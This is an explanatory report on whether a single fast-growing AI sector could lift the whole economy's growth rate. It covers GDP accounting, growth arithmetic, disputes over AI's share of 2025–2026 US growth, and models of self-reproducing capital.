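# Whether AI could speed up growth across the whole economy through a single fast-growing sector

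## What a growth transition is and what counts as the AI sector

Economic growth is the increase over time in what an economy produces. Since the Industrial Revolution, output per person in the industrial countries has grown at a remarkably steady rate of about 2% a year, and workers have received a roughly constant fraction of income. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) explains that growth theory still starts from this steadiness, which the economist Nicholas Kaldor described in 1957. The paper adds that the steadiness is an anomaly over a longer span, because the world's growth rate rose when the Industrial Revolution began, and that economic theory does not rule out another rise.

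Since 2023, spending on computing for artificial intelligence (AI) has grown much faster than 2% a year. It is a small part of the US economy, but it more than doubled in 2024 and again in 2025. One argument is that a sector growing this fast could, by itself, cause a lasting increase in the growth rate of the whole economy. Evaluating this argument requires a few concepts from national accounting and growth theory.

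### Measuring an economy

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of what a country produces in a year. Statisticians calculate it by adding up each producer's value added, which UNCTAD's *GDP* defines as output net of intermediate consumption. A baker who buys $1 worth of flour and electricity and sells a loaf for $4 has added $3. Adding up sales instead would count the flour twice, once in the miller's sales and again in the baker's. A sector's share of GDP is its value added divided by GDP.

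GDP also equals total spending on consumption, investment, government purchases and exports, minus imports. If a firm buys a $1,500 laptop made abroad, investment and imports both rise by $1,500, so GDP does not change. Much of the hardware for AI enters the US accounts this way.

How an AI service affects GDP also depends on who buys it. A household's chatbot subscription is final consumption and raises GDP directly. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) gives the example of a car maker, for which the same subscription is an intermediate input. The AI firm's value added rises, the car maker's falls by the same amount, and GDP rises only if the car maker produces more with the tool.

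Nominal output is measured at current prices, while real output is adjusted for price changes. A barber who gives as many haircuts as last year but charges $22 instead of $20 has 10% more nominal output and no more real output. In AI, real output has grown much faster than nominal output because prices have fallen. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) puts the nominal growth of the US "AI GDP" at about 145% a year in 2024 and 2025, and its real growth at about 2,600%. Most of the difference comes from inference, the running of finished models for users. Spending on inference grew about 2.4-fold a year while the price of output of a given quality fell by 94%, so each dollar bought about 16 times as much and the total volume grew roughly 39-fold.

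The 2,600% figure should be read with caution because it uses benchmark scores to measure quality, and Korinek and McKelvey concede that the link between benchmarks and economic value is uncertain. They calculate that the measured improvement would have added 4 percentage points to US real growth in 2025 if all of it had passed straight into final goods, which they call an upper bound. A sector can also grow very fast in real terms without ever becoming a large part of the economy. They give the example of computer chips, whose prices fell for decades almost as fast as their quality-adjusted volume rose, so the industry's share of GDP stayed modest and fairly stable.

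Growth economists divide the sources of output into labour, which is human work, and capital, which is the stock of produced things used to make other things. In the bakery, the baker is labour and the oven is capital. Productivity is output per unit of input, most often per hour worked. A baker who turns out 60 loaves an hour instead of 40 is 50% more productive, whether because of a second oven or a better method. Only the better method raises total factor productivity, which increases when output rises with no extra labour or capital.

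Capital accumulates along with output, as Trammell and Korinek put it, and labour does not. People can set aside part of this year's output and turn it into more ovens, but not into more bakers. This difference matters for the rest of the report.

How much this limits growth depends on whether the two are substitutes or complements. Butter and margarine are substitutes, because shoppers switch to one when the other gets more expensive. Bicycle frames and wheels are complements, because frames are useless without wheels. The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how substitutable two inputs are by the percentage change in the ratio in which they are used when their relative price changes by 1%. Suppose machines become 10% cheaper relative to labour. If σ is 2, firms use about 20% more machinery per hour of work, and machines' share of total cost rises. If σ is 0.5, they use only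 about 5% more, and the share falls. If σ is 1, the share stays about the same.

Trammell and Korinek take the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour (σ) to be no higher than 1 in today's economy. A shortage of people to work with the machines then limits how much growth more machines can bring. Labour is the bottleneck because it grows slowly and nothing can replace it. Their central question about AI is whether and when it will make capital a close enough substitute for labour to drive growth without more workers.

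### Booms, level effects and growth transitions

A year of fast growth can have three quite different causes, and only one of them is the subject of the argument.

An investment boom raises growth while spending is climbing. *AI data centers*, by the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking reached 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7%. A rise of that size adds at most 0.7 percentage points to GDP growth in total, spread over the period of the rise, and less after subtracting imports. If the share then stays at 1.4%, the spending contributes to growth only in proportion to its small share of the economy, and if the share falls, growth slows.

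A level effect is a one-time gain that lasts. Suppose a new tool lets every office do 10% more work with the same staff. Growth is faster while the tool spreads. Afterwards, the economy is 10% larger than it would have been but grows no faster than before.

A growth transition is a lasting rise in the growth rate, as happened with the Industrial Revolution. The economy then gets further and further ahead of where it would have been at the old rate. The table shows an economy with a starting size of 100.

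| Path | Annual growth | Year 3 | Year 10 | Year 20 | Year 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 2% throughout | 106 | 122 | 149 | 181 |
| Boom | 4% for three years, 0% for three, then 2% | 112 | 122 | 148 | 181 |
| Level effect | 3% for ten years, then 2% | 109 | 134 | 164 | 200 |
| Growth transition | 3% for ten years, then 4% | 109 | 134 | 199 | 294 |

In year 3, the boom looks better than either the level effect or the transition. The level effect and the transition have identical GDP figures for a decade, so an observer could not tell them apart during that time from GDP alone. The observer would also need to know what was producing the growth and whether it could continue.

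So far the US figures look most like the boom. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, calculated that US growth in the first half of 2025 would have been 0.1% at an annual rate without investment in information-processing equipment and software, which is about 4% of GDP (Fortune, 2025). His calculation doesn't account for imports. Carpinelli and her colleagues, economists at the Bank of Italy, subtracted imported computers and found that this cut technology investment's contribution in the first quarter of 2025 from more than 1 percentage point to almost 0.3. Over the first nine months, the contribution averaged about a fifth of growth. The analyst Joseph Politano estimated a smaller contribution for the whole year, 0.2 points out of 2.2, according to ColoradoBiz. For the first quarter of 2026, Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) gives a Federal Reserve estimate of about 0.73 points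 after subtracting imports, out of total growth of 2.1%.

A transition would have to show up outside investment, most obviously in productivity. In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, the Federal Reserve note behind that estimate, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) compared labour productivity in industries with high, medium and low exposure to AI. Productivity is growing faster in the more exposed industries, but the trends in all three groups have changed little. They conclude that the evidence fits "a buildout phase". They also warn that earlier widely used technologies raised measured productivity only years after the investment, so the absence of a signal in 2026 is weak evidence against a transition.

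Forecasts also need to be sorted into level effects and growth transitions. In one of Anthropic's scenarios, described in Open Magazine's *AI Could Boost US Economy but Squeeze Jobs and Wages, Anthropic Warns*, the US economy grows at about twice its normal rate and by 2030 is 8.3% larger than it would be without AI. Whether that is a level effect or the start of a transition depends on what happens after 2030. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, do estimate long-term growth, using a model calibrated to investment and stock-market data. Expected growth in the model is about 7% a year, with substantial risk around it.

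Permanent growth of 7% a year would be an unprecedented transition at the technological frontier, but it falls well short of what the literature calls explosive growth, which usually means growth about ten times faster than in recent decades. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) defines it as real gross world product (GDP summed over all countries) exceeding 130% of its highest value in any previous year. Because the comparison is with the previous peak, merely recovering from a crash does not count. The definition follows a 2021 report by the researcher Tom Davidson, which set the threshold at annual growth of more than 30%.

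The tenfold acceleration threshold matches the 30% threshold only because world output has lately grown by about 3% a year. For a rich country growing at 2%, a tenfold acceleration would mean 20%. An economy growing at 30% a year doubles in about two years and eight months, while one growing at 3% takes more than 23 years. Some theorists also use "explosive" in a stricter mathematical sense, for growth rates that rise without limit. The 30% threshold doesn't require this, and a growth transition can be much smaller, such as a lasting move from 2% to 4%.

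### Three things called the AI sector

National accounts have no separate category for AI, whose parts are spread across cloud computing, software, construction, computer equipment and professional services. Writers often mean different parts when they refer to "the AI sector". Broadly, the term covers all the firms and activities that produce AI services and the industries that supply them. Writers also use it in three narrower senses.

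The narrowest definition of the AI sector, from an ordinary user's point of view, is the work that AI systems do for customers, such as answering questions, writing code, or sorting claims for an insurer. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that US revenue from these services was $164 billion in 2025. They modeled this figure as the cost of the computing plus a 50% markup, because the companies disclose too little.

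The AI sector can also mean the industries that build and run the physical infrastructure for AI. These AI-producing industries design and make the chips, assemble them into servers, and build, power and run the data centres. Some arguments also include robots. American investment in this equipment is 1.4% of GDP, or somewhat more than $400 billion a year. Epoch AI calculated this by adding spending on data-centre construction and networking equipment to firms' spending on computers above the 2015 to 2022 trend. The estimate excludes power stations and may include some ordinary office computers. It covers purchases in the United States, but much of the value added comes from other countries. According to Carpinelli and her colleagues, American companies design most of the chips, factories in Taiwan and South Korea make most of them, and many of the finished servers come from Mexico and Vietnam.

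The last meaning is AI research, the work of making AI systems more capable or cheaper to run. Korinek and McKelvey value the computing used for training and research in 2025 at $110 billion. They assumed that this work takes half of all AI computing, because nobody publishes the actual share. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) argues that the developers of the most advanced models use only a minority of the world's AI computing power, and part of what they use goes to serving customers.

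These sums overlap, since the price of an AI service includes the rent of the chips it ran on, so they cannot be added together. To get a single number, Korinek and McKelvey imagine that all AI computing takes place on an island, which buys electricity, labour and chips from the human economy and sells AI services back. The island's GDP is the value of its AI services and training work, minus about $23 billion for power and labour. This came to $250 billion in 2025, about 0.8% of US GDP and roughly equal to the revenue of US passenger airlines. Chips do not count toward the total because the island imports them.

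The three also differ in how they could raise growth, so an argument about one does not carry over to another. Other businesses, such as hospitals and haulage firms, gain from AI only through AI services. The AI-producing industries could expand themselves if machines came to do the work of building more machines. Research could let each existing machine achieve more, without new factories. Korinek and McKelvey rely on an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed to train a model of given performance by about two thirds a year. In Trammell and Korinek's models, fully automating production would raise the growth rate dramatically even if humans still did the research. Automating research would speed up such a transformation but might not cause it alone.

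### The argument in four premises

The argument that a single fast-growing sector could bring about a growth transition needs all of the following.

1. The sector grows much faster than the rest of the economy. This is false if only its quality-adjusted volume soars, while prices fall so fast that its value added grows no faster than GDP.
2. It keeps growing fast as it becomes large. This is false if its growth sinks toward the economy's ordinary rate while it still makes up only a few per cent of GDP.
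3. Its growth feeds on its own output, which may mean that it pays for its own expansion, builds its own equipment or improves its own methods. This is false if every further expansion needs something from outside, such as skilled people or investors' money, that grows slowly or can dry up.
4. The gains reach the rest of the economy. This is false if other sectors remain limited by things that AI neither supplies nor replaces.

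The first premise clearly held in 2024 and 2025, in money as well as in volume, since 145% a year is far above the nominal growth of any large economy. But it is the only premise that an investment boom would satisfy just as well. If the second premise fails, the sector can still produce a level effect (a one-time rise in output), as a useful tool does once everybody has it. The third determines whether fast growth continues once the outside money and labour that started it stop coming in. If the fourth fails, the sector can keep multiplying its output while the wider economy grows at 2% a year.

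## How fast and for how long a small sector must grow to move the whole economy

A sector's contribution to economic growth depends on its size as well as how fast it grows. Suppose an economy produces $100 a year, of which the AI sector produces $1 and the rest of the economy $99. If the AI sector grows by 30% and the rest by 2%, the AI sector adds $0.30 and the rest adds $1.98. Total output rises by 2.28%, only slightly more than the 2% it would have risen if the AI sector had also grown by 2%.

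### Growth as a weighted average

The same calculation works for any numbers. Let A be the sector's output, R the output of the rest, and s the sector's share of the total at the start of the year. If the sector grows at the rate g_A and the rest at g_R, output increases by g_A × A + g_R × R. Dividing by total output gives the growth rate of the whole economy:

g = s × g_A + (1 − s) × g_R

Aggregate growth is the average of the sectors' growth rates, weighted by their shares. This is an accounting identity, so it holds whatever causes the growth. Rearranging it gives g = g_R + s × (g_A − g_R), so aggregate growth exceeds growth in the rest of the economy by the sector's share times the difference between its growth rate and the rest's. In the example, that is 1% of 28 percentage points, or 0.28 points.

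A sector that grows faster than the rest of the economy becomes a larger share of it, so the sector's growth has more effect on the total. Each year the ratio of the sector's output (A) to the rest's (R) is multiplied by (1 + g_A)/(1 + g_R), which in the example is 1.30/1.02, or about 1.27. For total growth to reach 10%, the sector must add 8 points to the 2% baseline. Because it grows 28 points faster than the rest, its share must be 8/28, or 28.6%. The ratio of A to R must therefore rise from 1/99 to 0.4, a 39.6-fold increase, which takes about 15 years.

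If the sector doubles every year, its lead is 98 points and it needs a share of only 8.2%. The ratio has to rise 8.8-fold and nearly doubles each year, so this takes a little over 3 years. The faster sector reaches the required share sooner partly because it grows faster and partly because that share is much smaller.

| Years from start | Share of GDP, sector growing 30% a year | Growth of whole economy | Share of GDP, sector doubling yearly | Growth of whole economy |
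|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 2.3% | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| 1 | 1.3% | 2.4% | 1.9% | 3.9% |
| 3 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 7.1% | 8.9% |
| 5 | 3.3% | 2.9% | 22.6% | 24.2% |
| 10 | 10.3% | 4.9% | 89.5% | 89.7% |
| 15 | 27.8% | 9.8% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

The last entries for the doubling sector are absurd because nothing in the formula rules them out. In the column for a sector growing at 30%, total growth approaches 30% but never reaches it, because the average includes the slower-growing rest of the economy. To meet the usual definition of explosive growth, the driving sector must therefore grow faster than 30%, or the rest must speed up too. A sector that doubles every year would bring total growth to 30% after about five and a half years.

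A forecast of when a sector will reach 10% of GDP is more sensitive to an error in its growth rate than to an equally large error in its starting share. If the sector begins at 0.1% of GDP instead of 1%, it reaches 10% about nine and a half years later at 30% annual growth, and about three and a half years later if it doubles yearly.

The table also assumes that the sector's prices don't fall as its volume rises. The weights are shares of GDP in money terms, while the growth rates are real. If the sector's prices do fall, its weight grows more slowly than in the table, or even shrinks. A sector that doubled its volume every year for decades but stayed at 1% of GDP would add only about one percentage point to growth each year.

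Peter McCluskey, a writer on AI and investment, applied this kind of reasoning to semiconductors. Assuming that productivity in the other big sectors stayed mostly stagnant, he estimated that the chip industry by itself would become the main driver of faster growth around 2040 if it grew 30% a year, or around 2030 if it grew 100% a year. He thought both rates were plausible because AI would greatly increase demand for chips, and he accepted that energy use would also have to rise.

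McCluskey gave these dates as rough ones, with no starting share and no threshold for being the main driver, so nobody can reproduce them exactly. But the ten-year gap between them roughly matches the gap of about 12 years between the two cases in the worked example. His dates hold only if the industry's value added grows at 30% or 100% a year, and measuring growth by a count of chips or calculations instead will always make the date look closer. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that the physical computing output of the US AI economy, measured in units of one standard Nvidia chip, grew by more than 200% in both 2024 and 2025, more than twice McCluskey's faster rate. Spending on that computing grew by a little over 140%, because each dollar bought more of it.

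### Why a growth rate measured at 1% says little about 10%

In both paths in the table, the sector's growth rate stays fixed for years. The second premise is that a real sector can sustain such growth, and the identity can't show whether that is true.

The figures for AI show how much total growth depends on how long the sector's fast growth lasts. The AI GDP that Korinek and McKelvey constructed was about 0.8% of US GDP in 2025 and was growing at 145% a year. If prices stay constant, the rest of the economy grows at 2% a year and AI GDP keeps growing at 145%, total growth is 3.1% in 2026, 4.7% in 2027, 8.4% in 2028 and 16% in 2029. If the sector's growth rate instead halves every year after 2026, to 73% in 2027, 36% in 2028 and so on, total growth is again 3.1% in 2026, peaks at 3.3% in 2027 and is back near 2% by 2031, with the sector at about 5% of GDP. Both forecasts use the same data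 up to 2025 and predict the same growth for 2026, but the first ends in a growth transition and the second in a level effect.

A fast-growing sector is likely to slow somewhat as it gets larger. Growing from 0.1% to 1% of the economy takes an extra 0.9% of total output, while growing from 1% to 10% takes an extra 9%, and another tenfold rise in share is impossible. A very small sector can hire electricians, borrow money and buy power without much effect on their prices, but a large one bids up the cost of its own inputs. *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (Baker, 2026) describes AI construction in the United States as having reached this stage. It cites reports from businesses in several parts of the country that they cannot get construction workers, and a fall in construction other than data centres since the start of 2025.

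So far, though, growth in AI spending has not consistently slowed. In Korinek and McKelvey's US estimates, AI GDP rose from about 0.35% of the economy in 2024 to 0.8% in 2025, and its growth rate stayed the same. Their alternative method, based on worldwide chip sales, shows spending growth slowing from 291% in 2024 to 166% in 2025. Wachter and Wachter find that growth in the combined capital expenditure of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle sped up from 51% in 2024 to 69% in 2025, and forecasts put it at 98% for 2026.

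Another three years of 98% growth would bring the five companies' spending to about $5.9 trillion in 2029, more than all private fixed investment in the United States in 2026, which comes to about $5.5 trillion including housing. Wachter and Wachter's estimate for 2027, based on each company's contracts and commitments, implies growth of 44%. Extrapolations also depend heavily on the years chosen. The five companies' spending grew by an average of 35% a year from 2022 to 2025 and 71% a year from 2023 to 2026, and a forecaster could defend using either rate.

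If a sector has kept up its growth rate through several doublings, that is some evidence that the growth will continue, because it rules out the bottlenecks that would have appeared already. But the bottlenecks that matter for a growth transition appear as the sector grows from 1% to 30% of GDP, and no one can observe those in a sector that has only just reached 1%.

### Revenue, investment and quality-adjusted output

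The identity uses the AI sector's value added, which the national accounts do not report separately. Writers use revenue, investment or quality-adjusted output instead, and these measures make the same two years look very different.

| Measure | Level in 2025 | Growth in 2024 | Growth in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US revenue from AI services, modelled (Korinek and McKelvey) | $164 billion, about 0.5% of US GDP | 145% | 142% |
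| Worldwide capital expenditure of five US companies (Wachter and Wachter) | $381 billion, equal to 1.2% of US GDP | 51% | 69% |
| Quality-adjusted US AI production (Korinek and McKelvey) | index only | 2,290% | 2,271% |

Of the three measures, revenue is the closest to what customers currently think AI is worth. The best-known revenue figures are the run rates of OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI developers. A run rate is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so for a fast-growing company it can be much higher than a year's actual sales. If monthly revenue triples steadily over a year, the run rate at the end is more than 50% higher than that year's sales. Run rates also come from company statements and anonymous sources more often than from audited accounts, and companies differ in what they count, for example when a cloud provider resells their models and keeps part of the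 price. Adding the developers' revenue to that of their cloud providers counts some of the money twice.

The modelled figure in the table avoids some of these problems but has others. Korinek and McKelvey estimate how much computing American data centres deliver from their electricity use and the types of chip installed, and value it at the lowest contract rates for renting each chip. They assign half of it to serving users and add the 50% markup, so estimated revenue grows exactly as fast as spending on computing. The estimate wouldn't show whether companies were giving away more of their services or cutting their margins, and it values free chatbot conversations the same as paid ones. It is therefore a reasonable measure of activity but weak evidence that customers are willing to pay for it.

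Companies invest now in the hope of revenue later, so their investment can be more than twice as large as their revenue. The five companies' capital expenditure was $155 billion in 2022, or 0.6% of US GDP, and is forecast to be $755 billion in 2026, or 2.4%. Wachter and Wachter compare this with the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s, when investment peaked at about 1.5% of GDP.

Neither percentage is strictly a share of GDP, because each compares the companies' worldwide spending with American output alone. The totals also include warehouses, offices and ordinary cloud computing, which made up much of the $155 billion in 2022. But they leave out xAI and four smaller companies that own AI data centres, which together invested about $38 billion in 2025. Epoch AI's lower figure of 1.4% for early 2026 covers only spending in the United States. Even an accurate investment share measures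 spending, so it overstates the sector's weight in American production to the extent that the equipment is imported.

Quality-adjusted output is meant to measure how much AI work is done, regardless of its price. Korinek and McKelvey start from the cheapest model at each level of benchmark performance on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. The price per token (roughly a word fragment) at a given level of performance fell by about 97% a year. Models' answers also became about 2.2 times longer each year, so the same task took more tokens and the price of a comparable answer fell by 94%. Combining this with the slower improvement in training gives quality-adjusted output growth of almost 2,300% in both years.

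That number can't go straight into the identity, because the identity's weights are reliable only when prices change by modest amounts. If it could, it would imply an extraordinary contribution to growth even at a share of 0.5%. The increase in American AI services between 2024 and 2025 was worth about $2.5 trillion at 2024 prices, close to 9% of GDP, but about $160 billion at 2025 prices, or 0.5% of GDP. Official US statistics use an average of the two methods, which here is near the 4 percentage points that Korinek and McKelvey give as an upper bound.

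Not all users benefit from the falling prices, either. The two economists acknowledge that many pay for the newest model to do work that an older, much cheaper one could do.

The three measures diverge because prices are collapsing and because investment comes years before the sales meant to repay it. Some of the value also never appears as a sale. Brookings, a Washington research institute, notes that people get many AI tools free, or as new features in software whose price hasn't changed, and that the time they save isn't counted in measured output. For a growth transition, revenue and value added are the series to follow, because only they can raise the sector's weight in the economy. Quality-adjusted output better indicates what AI could do if other industries found uses for all of it.

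### The dispute over AI's part in US growth

During 2025 many American politicians and investors came to believe that AI was holding up the economy. The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington* traces how the belief spread and how forecasters then began to doubt it. Estimates of AI spending's contribution to growth ranged from 92% for the first half of 2025 to "basically zero" for the whole year. The lower estimate came from Joseph Briggs and his colleagues at Goldman Sachs, and economists at Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan Chase also arrived at very low numbers.

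These estimates all come from the same national accounts and disagree mostly about imports. Roughly three quarters of the cost of an AI data centre goes on computers, chips and other equipment. Suppose a company spends $100 billion on data centres and buys all of the equipment abroad. Investment rises by $100 billion and imports by $75 billion, so GDP rises by $25 billion. An economist who counts only the investment reports a contribution four times as large as one who subtracts the imports.

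Joseph Politano told The Spokesman-Review that economists do not usually subtract imports when they calculate a single sector's contribution to growth. If they subtract them for AI but not for cars or clothing, AI will look small by comparison. Politano thinks an exception is right here because so much of the equipment is imported, and he puts AI's contribution at 0.2 points out of 2.2.

The disagreement is also about what to count. Hannah Rubinton of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis and a co-author found that AI-related investment contributed about 39% of growth in the first nine months of 2025. They included all business spending on software, computers and research, much of which had nothing to do with AI. Rubinton stands by the calculation but thinks 39% is probably the maximum, and she does not think AI is propping up the economy.

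A sector's measured contribution to growth also depends on the comparison used. Panday and Gruenwald, writing for the financial data company S&P Global, report that data centres and related high-tech spending accounted for 80% of the growth in private domestic demand in the first half of 2025. They also report that GDP in the second quarter was only about half a percentage point larger than it would have been if this spending had followed its 2011 to 2022 trend. The 80% figure leaves out trade, so it counts imported servers in full. It also attributes all growth in high-tech spending to AI, although businesses were already buying more computers and software every year before ChatGPT existed.

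Finally, a sector's share of growth depends on how much the whole economy grew, so contributions in percentage points are much safer to compare. A contribution of one percentage point is all of the growth when the economy grows by 1%, but only a quarter of it when the economy grows by 4%. The most dramatic claims date from the first half of 2025, when growth was weak and companies were rushing to import goods before new tariffs took effect.

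On balance, the low estimates better measure how much AI investment added directly to American production in 2025, but they leave out indirect effects. Rising AI share prices made many households richer, and some of them spent more. But AI projects may also have taken workers and loans from other projects that would have counted toward GDP. The identity captures neither effect because it treats the growth of the rest of the economy as given. Subtracting imports also makes sense only when measuring a single country's output. A server assembled in Mexico with a Taiwanese chip adds nothing to US GDP when an American company buys it, but it does add to world output, which is what the usual definition of explosive growth refers to.

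### The third quarter of 2026

The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the US national accounts, first estimated that the US economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second (*GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026*, 2026). Four weeks later, it raised the third-quarter figure to 4.3% (*GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026*, 2026). An annual rate is how much output would grow if the quarter's pace lasted a full year. Output in the quarter itself rose by about 1.1%.

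AI made up a large part of what companies bought in the third quarter. Investment in information-processing equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4% and investment in software at 9.6%, while spending on housing fell, according to the first estimate, reported in Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026). The second estimate raised growth in all business equipment spending to 21.8%, and Khaleej Times' *US economy roars ahead in third quarter, inflation remains high in October* (2026) attributes the upward revision in business investment mostly to AI.

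Imports rose at the same time. Menzie Chinn's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (Econbrowser, 2026) compares investment in computers and software with imports of computers, parts and semiconductors. After the revision, the investment added about as much to growth as the imports subtracted. Chinn's investment figure leaves out the construction of data centres and power stations, which takes place in the United States, so AI's total contribution was probably positive.

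Some accounts of the same quarter go further and describe AI as a drag on growth. Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* reports an estimate from analysts at the Russian firm Eyler that imports of AI equipment took about 1.5 percentage points off US growth. Zahn's *US economy grew more in 3rd quarter than previously estimated* likewise suggests that chip imports pushed down the first estimate. Both accounts give only half of the calculation, since an imported chip also counts as investment or as an addition to inventories, and the two entries cancel. Imports can lower measured growth only if the matching purchase is missing from the data or recorded in a different quarter.

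The revision from 3.4% to 4.3% shows that growth estimates can be imprecise. Consumer spending accounted for part of the revision, but software led the increase in investment, mainly because of new data on software prices, according to The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026). Dividing the same spending by a lower price gives a larger volume, so measured real growth can rise even if nobody spends more. BEA's third estimate, due on 23 December 2026, may change the figure again.

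Baker notes that prices of computers and related equipment had been falling but rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter, as demand for chips exceeded supply. Higher hardware prices raise the AI-producing industries' share of spending even if the number of machines doesn't increase. This could increase the sector's weight in the economy, but rising prices are also what one would expect if the sector had begun to run short of inputs.

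A single quarter at 4.3% is also well within the normal range. BEA's *GDP Price Index* (2026), a page that collects the agency's successive releases, shows GDP growth of 4.4% in the third quarter of 2025, as estimated in early 2026, and 0.5% in the fourth. Nobody took either figure as the start or end of a growth transition.

Investment alone could not produce a transition, because it adds almost nothing to growth once its share of GDP stops rising. The five companies' planned increase in investment from $381 billion to $755 billion would add about 1.2 percentage points to US growth in 2026 if they bought everything from American producers at unchanged prices. To add as much each year after that, their spending would have to keep rising by another 1.2% of GDP annually.

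A very fast-growing AI sector would be visible in GDP figures within a few years, but a slower one would be harder to detect. A sector at 1% of GDP that doubles in a year adds about one percentage point to growth, which is close to the size of the revision to one quarter's figure. If it kept doubling, the economy would be growing at almost 9% after three years, too fast for revisions to obscure. A few more years of ordinary growth would therefore be strong evidence against the fastest scenarios, but weak evidence against a sector growing at 30% a year, which would raise total growth only from 2.3% to 2.9% over five years. Detecting that slower path early would require separate accounts for the AI sector, kept long enough to show whether its value added still grows at the same rate once it reaches 3% or 10% of GDP.

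## When a sector's growth can sustain itself

The third premise of the argument is that the sector's own output can replace the outside money and workers it depends on at first.

### Self-financing, self-reproducing and self-improving sectors

People who call a sector's growth self-sustaining may mean that the sector is self-financing, self-reproducing or self-improving. A sector can be any one of these without being the others.

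A self-financing sector pays for its own expansion out of its sales, as when a hairdressing chain opens each new salon with profits from its existing ones. The chain isn't self-reproducing, because salons can't produce hairdressers, or self-improving, because doing more haircuts doesn't make later ones quicker.

A sector is self-reproducing if its output supplies all the inputs needed to make more of it, and none of those inputs is fixed in quantity. Every existing industry employs people, so a pure example has to be imaginary. Suppose that robots in a desert, with far more land and ore than they can use, build solar panels and use the power to build more robots of the same design. Their number could double every few years. The sector isn't self-financing, because the robots sell nothing, and later robots work no better than earlier ones.

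The output of a self-improving sector raises the sector's own productivity. For example, volunteers who maintain a free programming tool use the current version to write the next one, and each version speeds up their work a little. But they earn nothing from the tool, and improving it doesn't create more volunteers.

Self-financing protects a sector from investors who lose interest. It doesn't help with inputs whose supply money can't increase, so a profitable sector that is short of electricians can only bid up their wages. Self-reproduction removes that limit because the sector makes the inputs it needs to grow. Self-improvement affects whether the growth rate stays constant or rises.

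### Why ordinary capital accumulation stalls

Investment alone doesn't produce lasting growth in an ordinary economy. Suppose an economy has 100 machines and a fixed number of workers, and produces goods worth 50 machines a year. People save half of the output and turn it into 25 new machines, while 10 old ones wear out, so the stock of machines grows by 15%.

That rate can't last, because the same workers have to operate more and more machines. If capital earns one third of income, as it roughly does in practice, the standard formula implies that doubling the number of machines raises output by only 26%. With 200 machines, the economy produces 63 a year and saves 31.5, while 20 machines wear out, so the stock grows by just under 6%. At 395 machines, new investment only replaces what wears out, and growth stops. Saving more only delays this. Even if people saved everything, growth would stop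 at about 1,120 machines.

In the growth model that the economist Robert Solow published in 1956, lasting growth in output per person has to come from technology that makes each worker more productive.

### Capital that reproduces itself

Now suppose that machines can do everything the workers do, including building machines. Output is then proportional to the number of machines, Y = AK, where K is the stock of capital and A is the output of one machine. Trammell and Korinek interpret A as the number of machines that a machine can build in a year. If people save a fraction s of output, and a fraction d of the machines wears out each year, then

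change in K = sAK − dK

Dividing by K gives the growth rate of capital, sA − d. With A = 0.5, s = 0.5 and d = 0.1, the rate is 0.25 − 0.1 = 0.15, or 15% a year.

This economy starts out growing at the same rate as the one with fixed labour, but its growth never slows. Each new machine adds as much output as the last, because the machines don't have to share a limited number of workers. The stock of machines doubles about every five years without any technological progress.

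By the same formula, growth would be zero if the machines wore out or became obsolete at 25% a year instead of 10%, because all the reinvested output would go on replacements. Even with 10% depreciation, growth is 15%, which is too slow to be explosive. Reaching 30% with the same saving and depreciation rates would take an A of 0.8.

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate growth in a version of this model in which investors can buy both ordinary capital and AI workers. Using US figures for capital and labour, they calculate that output would grow by more than 30% a year, with no technological progress, if an AI system able to replace an average worker cost little enough. They estimate that cost at about $15,000 by dividing the computation they attribute to a human brain (10^15 operations a second) by the operations per second that a dollar of hardware can perform. At that price, a saving rate of 20%,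 which is ordinary by historical standards, is enough for this growth. At $30,000, their formula requires a saving rate of about 32%.

The estimate assumes that AI software can do a worker's whole job as efficiently as a brain does, which nobody has shown to be possible on today's hardware. It also assumes that capital and AI workers lose much less than 30% of their value a year. If the hardware became obsolete quickly, growth would be slower, for the same reason as in the simple formula.

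### How much of the economy has to reproduce itself

Machines don't have to take over everything for this kind of growth to last. In *Long Run Policy Analysis and Long Run Growth*, Rebelo (1990) found that growth can continue forever without technological progress if there is a "core" of capital goods that producers can make without relying, directly or indirectly, on anything fixed in quantity. For example, if robots assemble robots but each robot needs a sensor that only a few hundred specialists can make, the robots are not part of a core.

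In Rebelo's basic model, some of the capital makes more capital, and the rest combines with a fixed amount of land to make consumer goods. Capital grows at a steady rate, and consumption grows at a slower steady rate. A country with more land consumes more but grows at the same rate. Rebelo then adds another capital good that requires land, and growth still continues. Growth fades to zero only if every capital good requires land, and even then it can continue if doubling all inputs more than doubles output.

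Where bottlenecks lie therefore matters more than how many there are. If AI couldn't replace nurses, the core could keep growing, and health care would become expensive compared with machines. But if AI couldn't replace a few technicians whom chip factories need, there would be no core. A core made up only of machines requires an assumption that Rebelo's did not, because he counted people's skills as capital that education can increase without limit.

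Debraj Ray and Dilip Mookherjee worked out what this assumption requires in *Growth, automation, and the long-run share of labor* (2021). In their model, every industry combines machinery with tasks that either people or robots can do. Their self-replication condition applies only to the industry that makes robots. It requires that, if machinery is cheap enough, a fully automated robot industry produce more robot services than it uses up.

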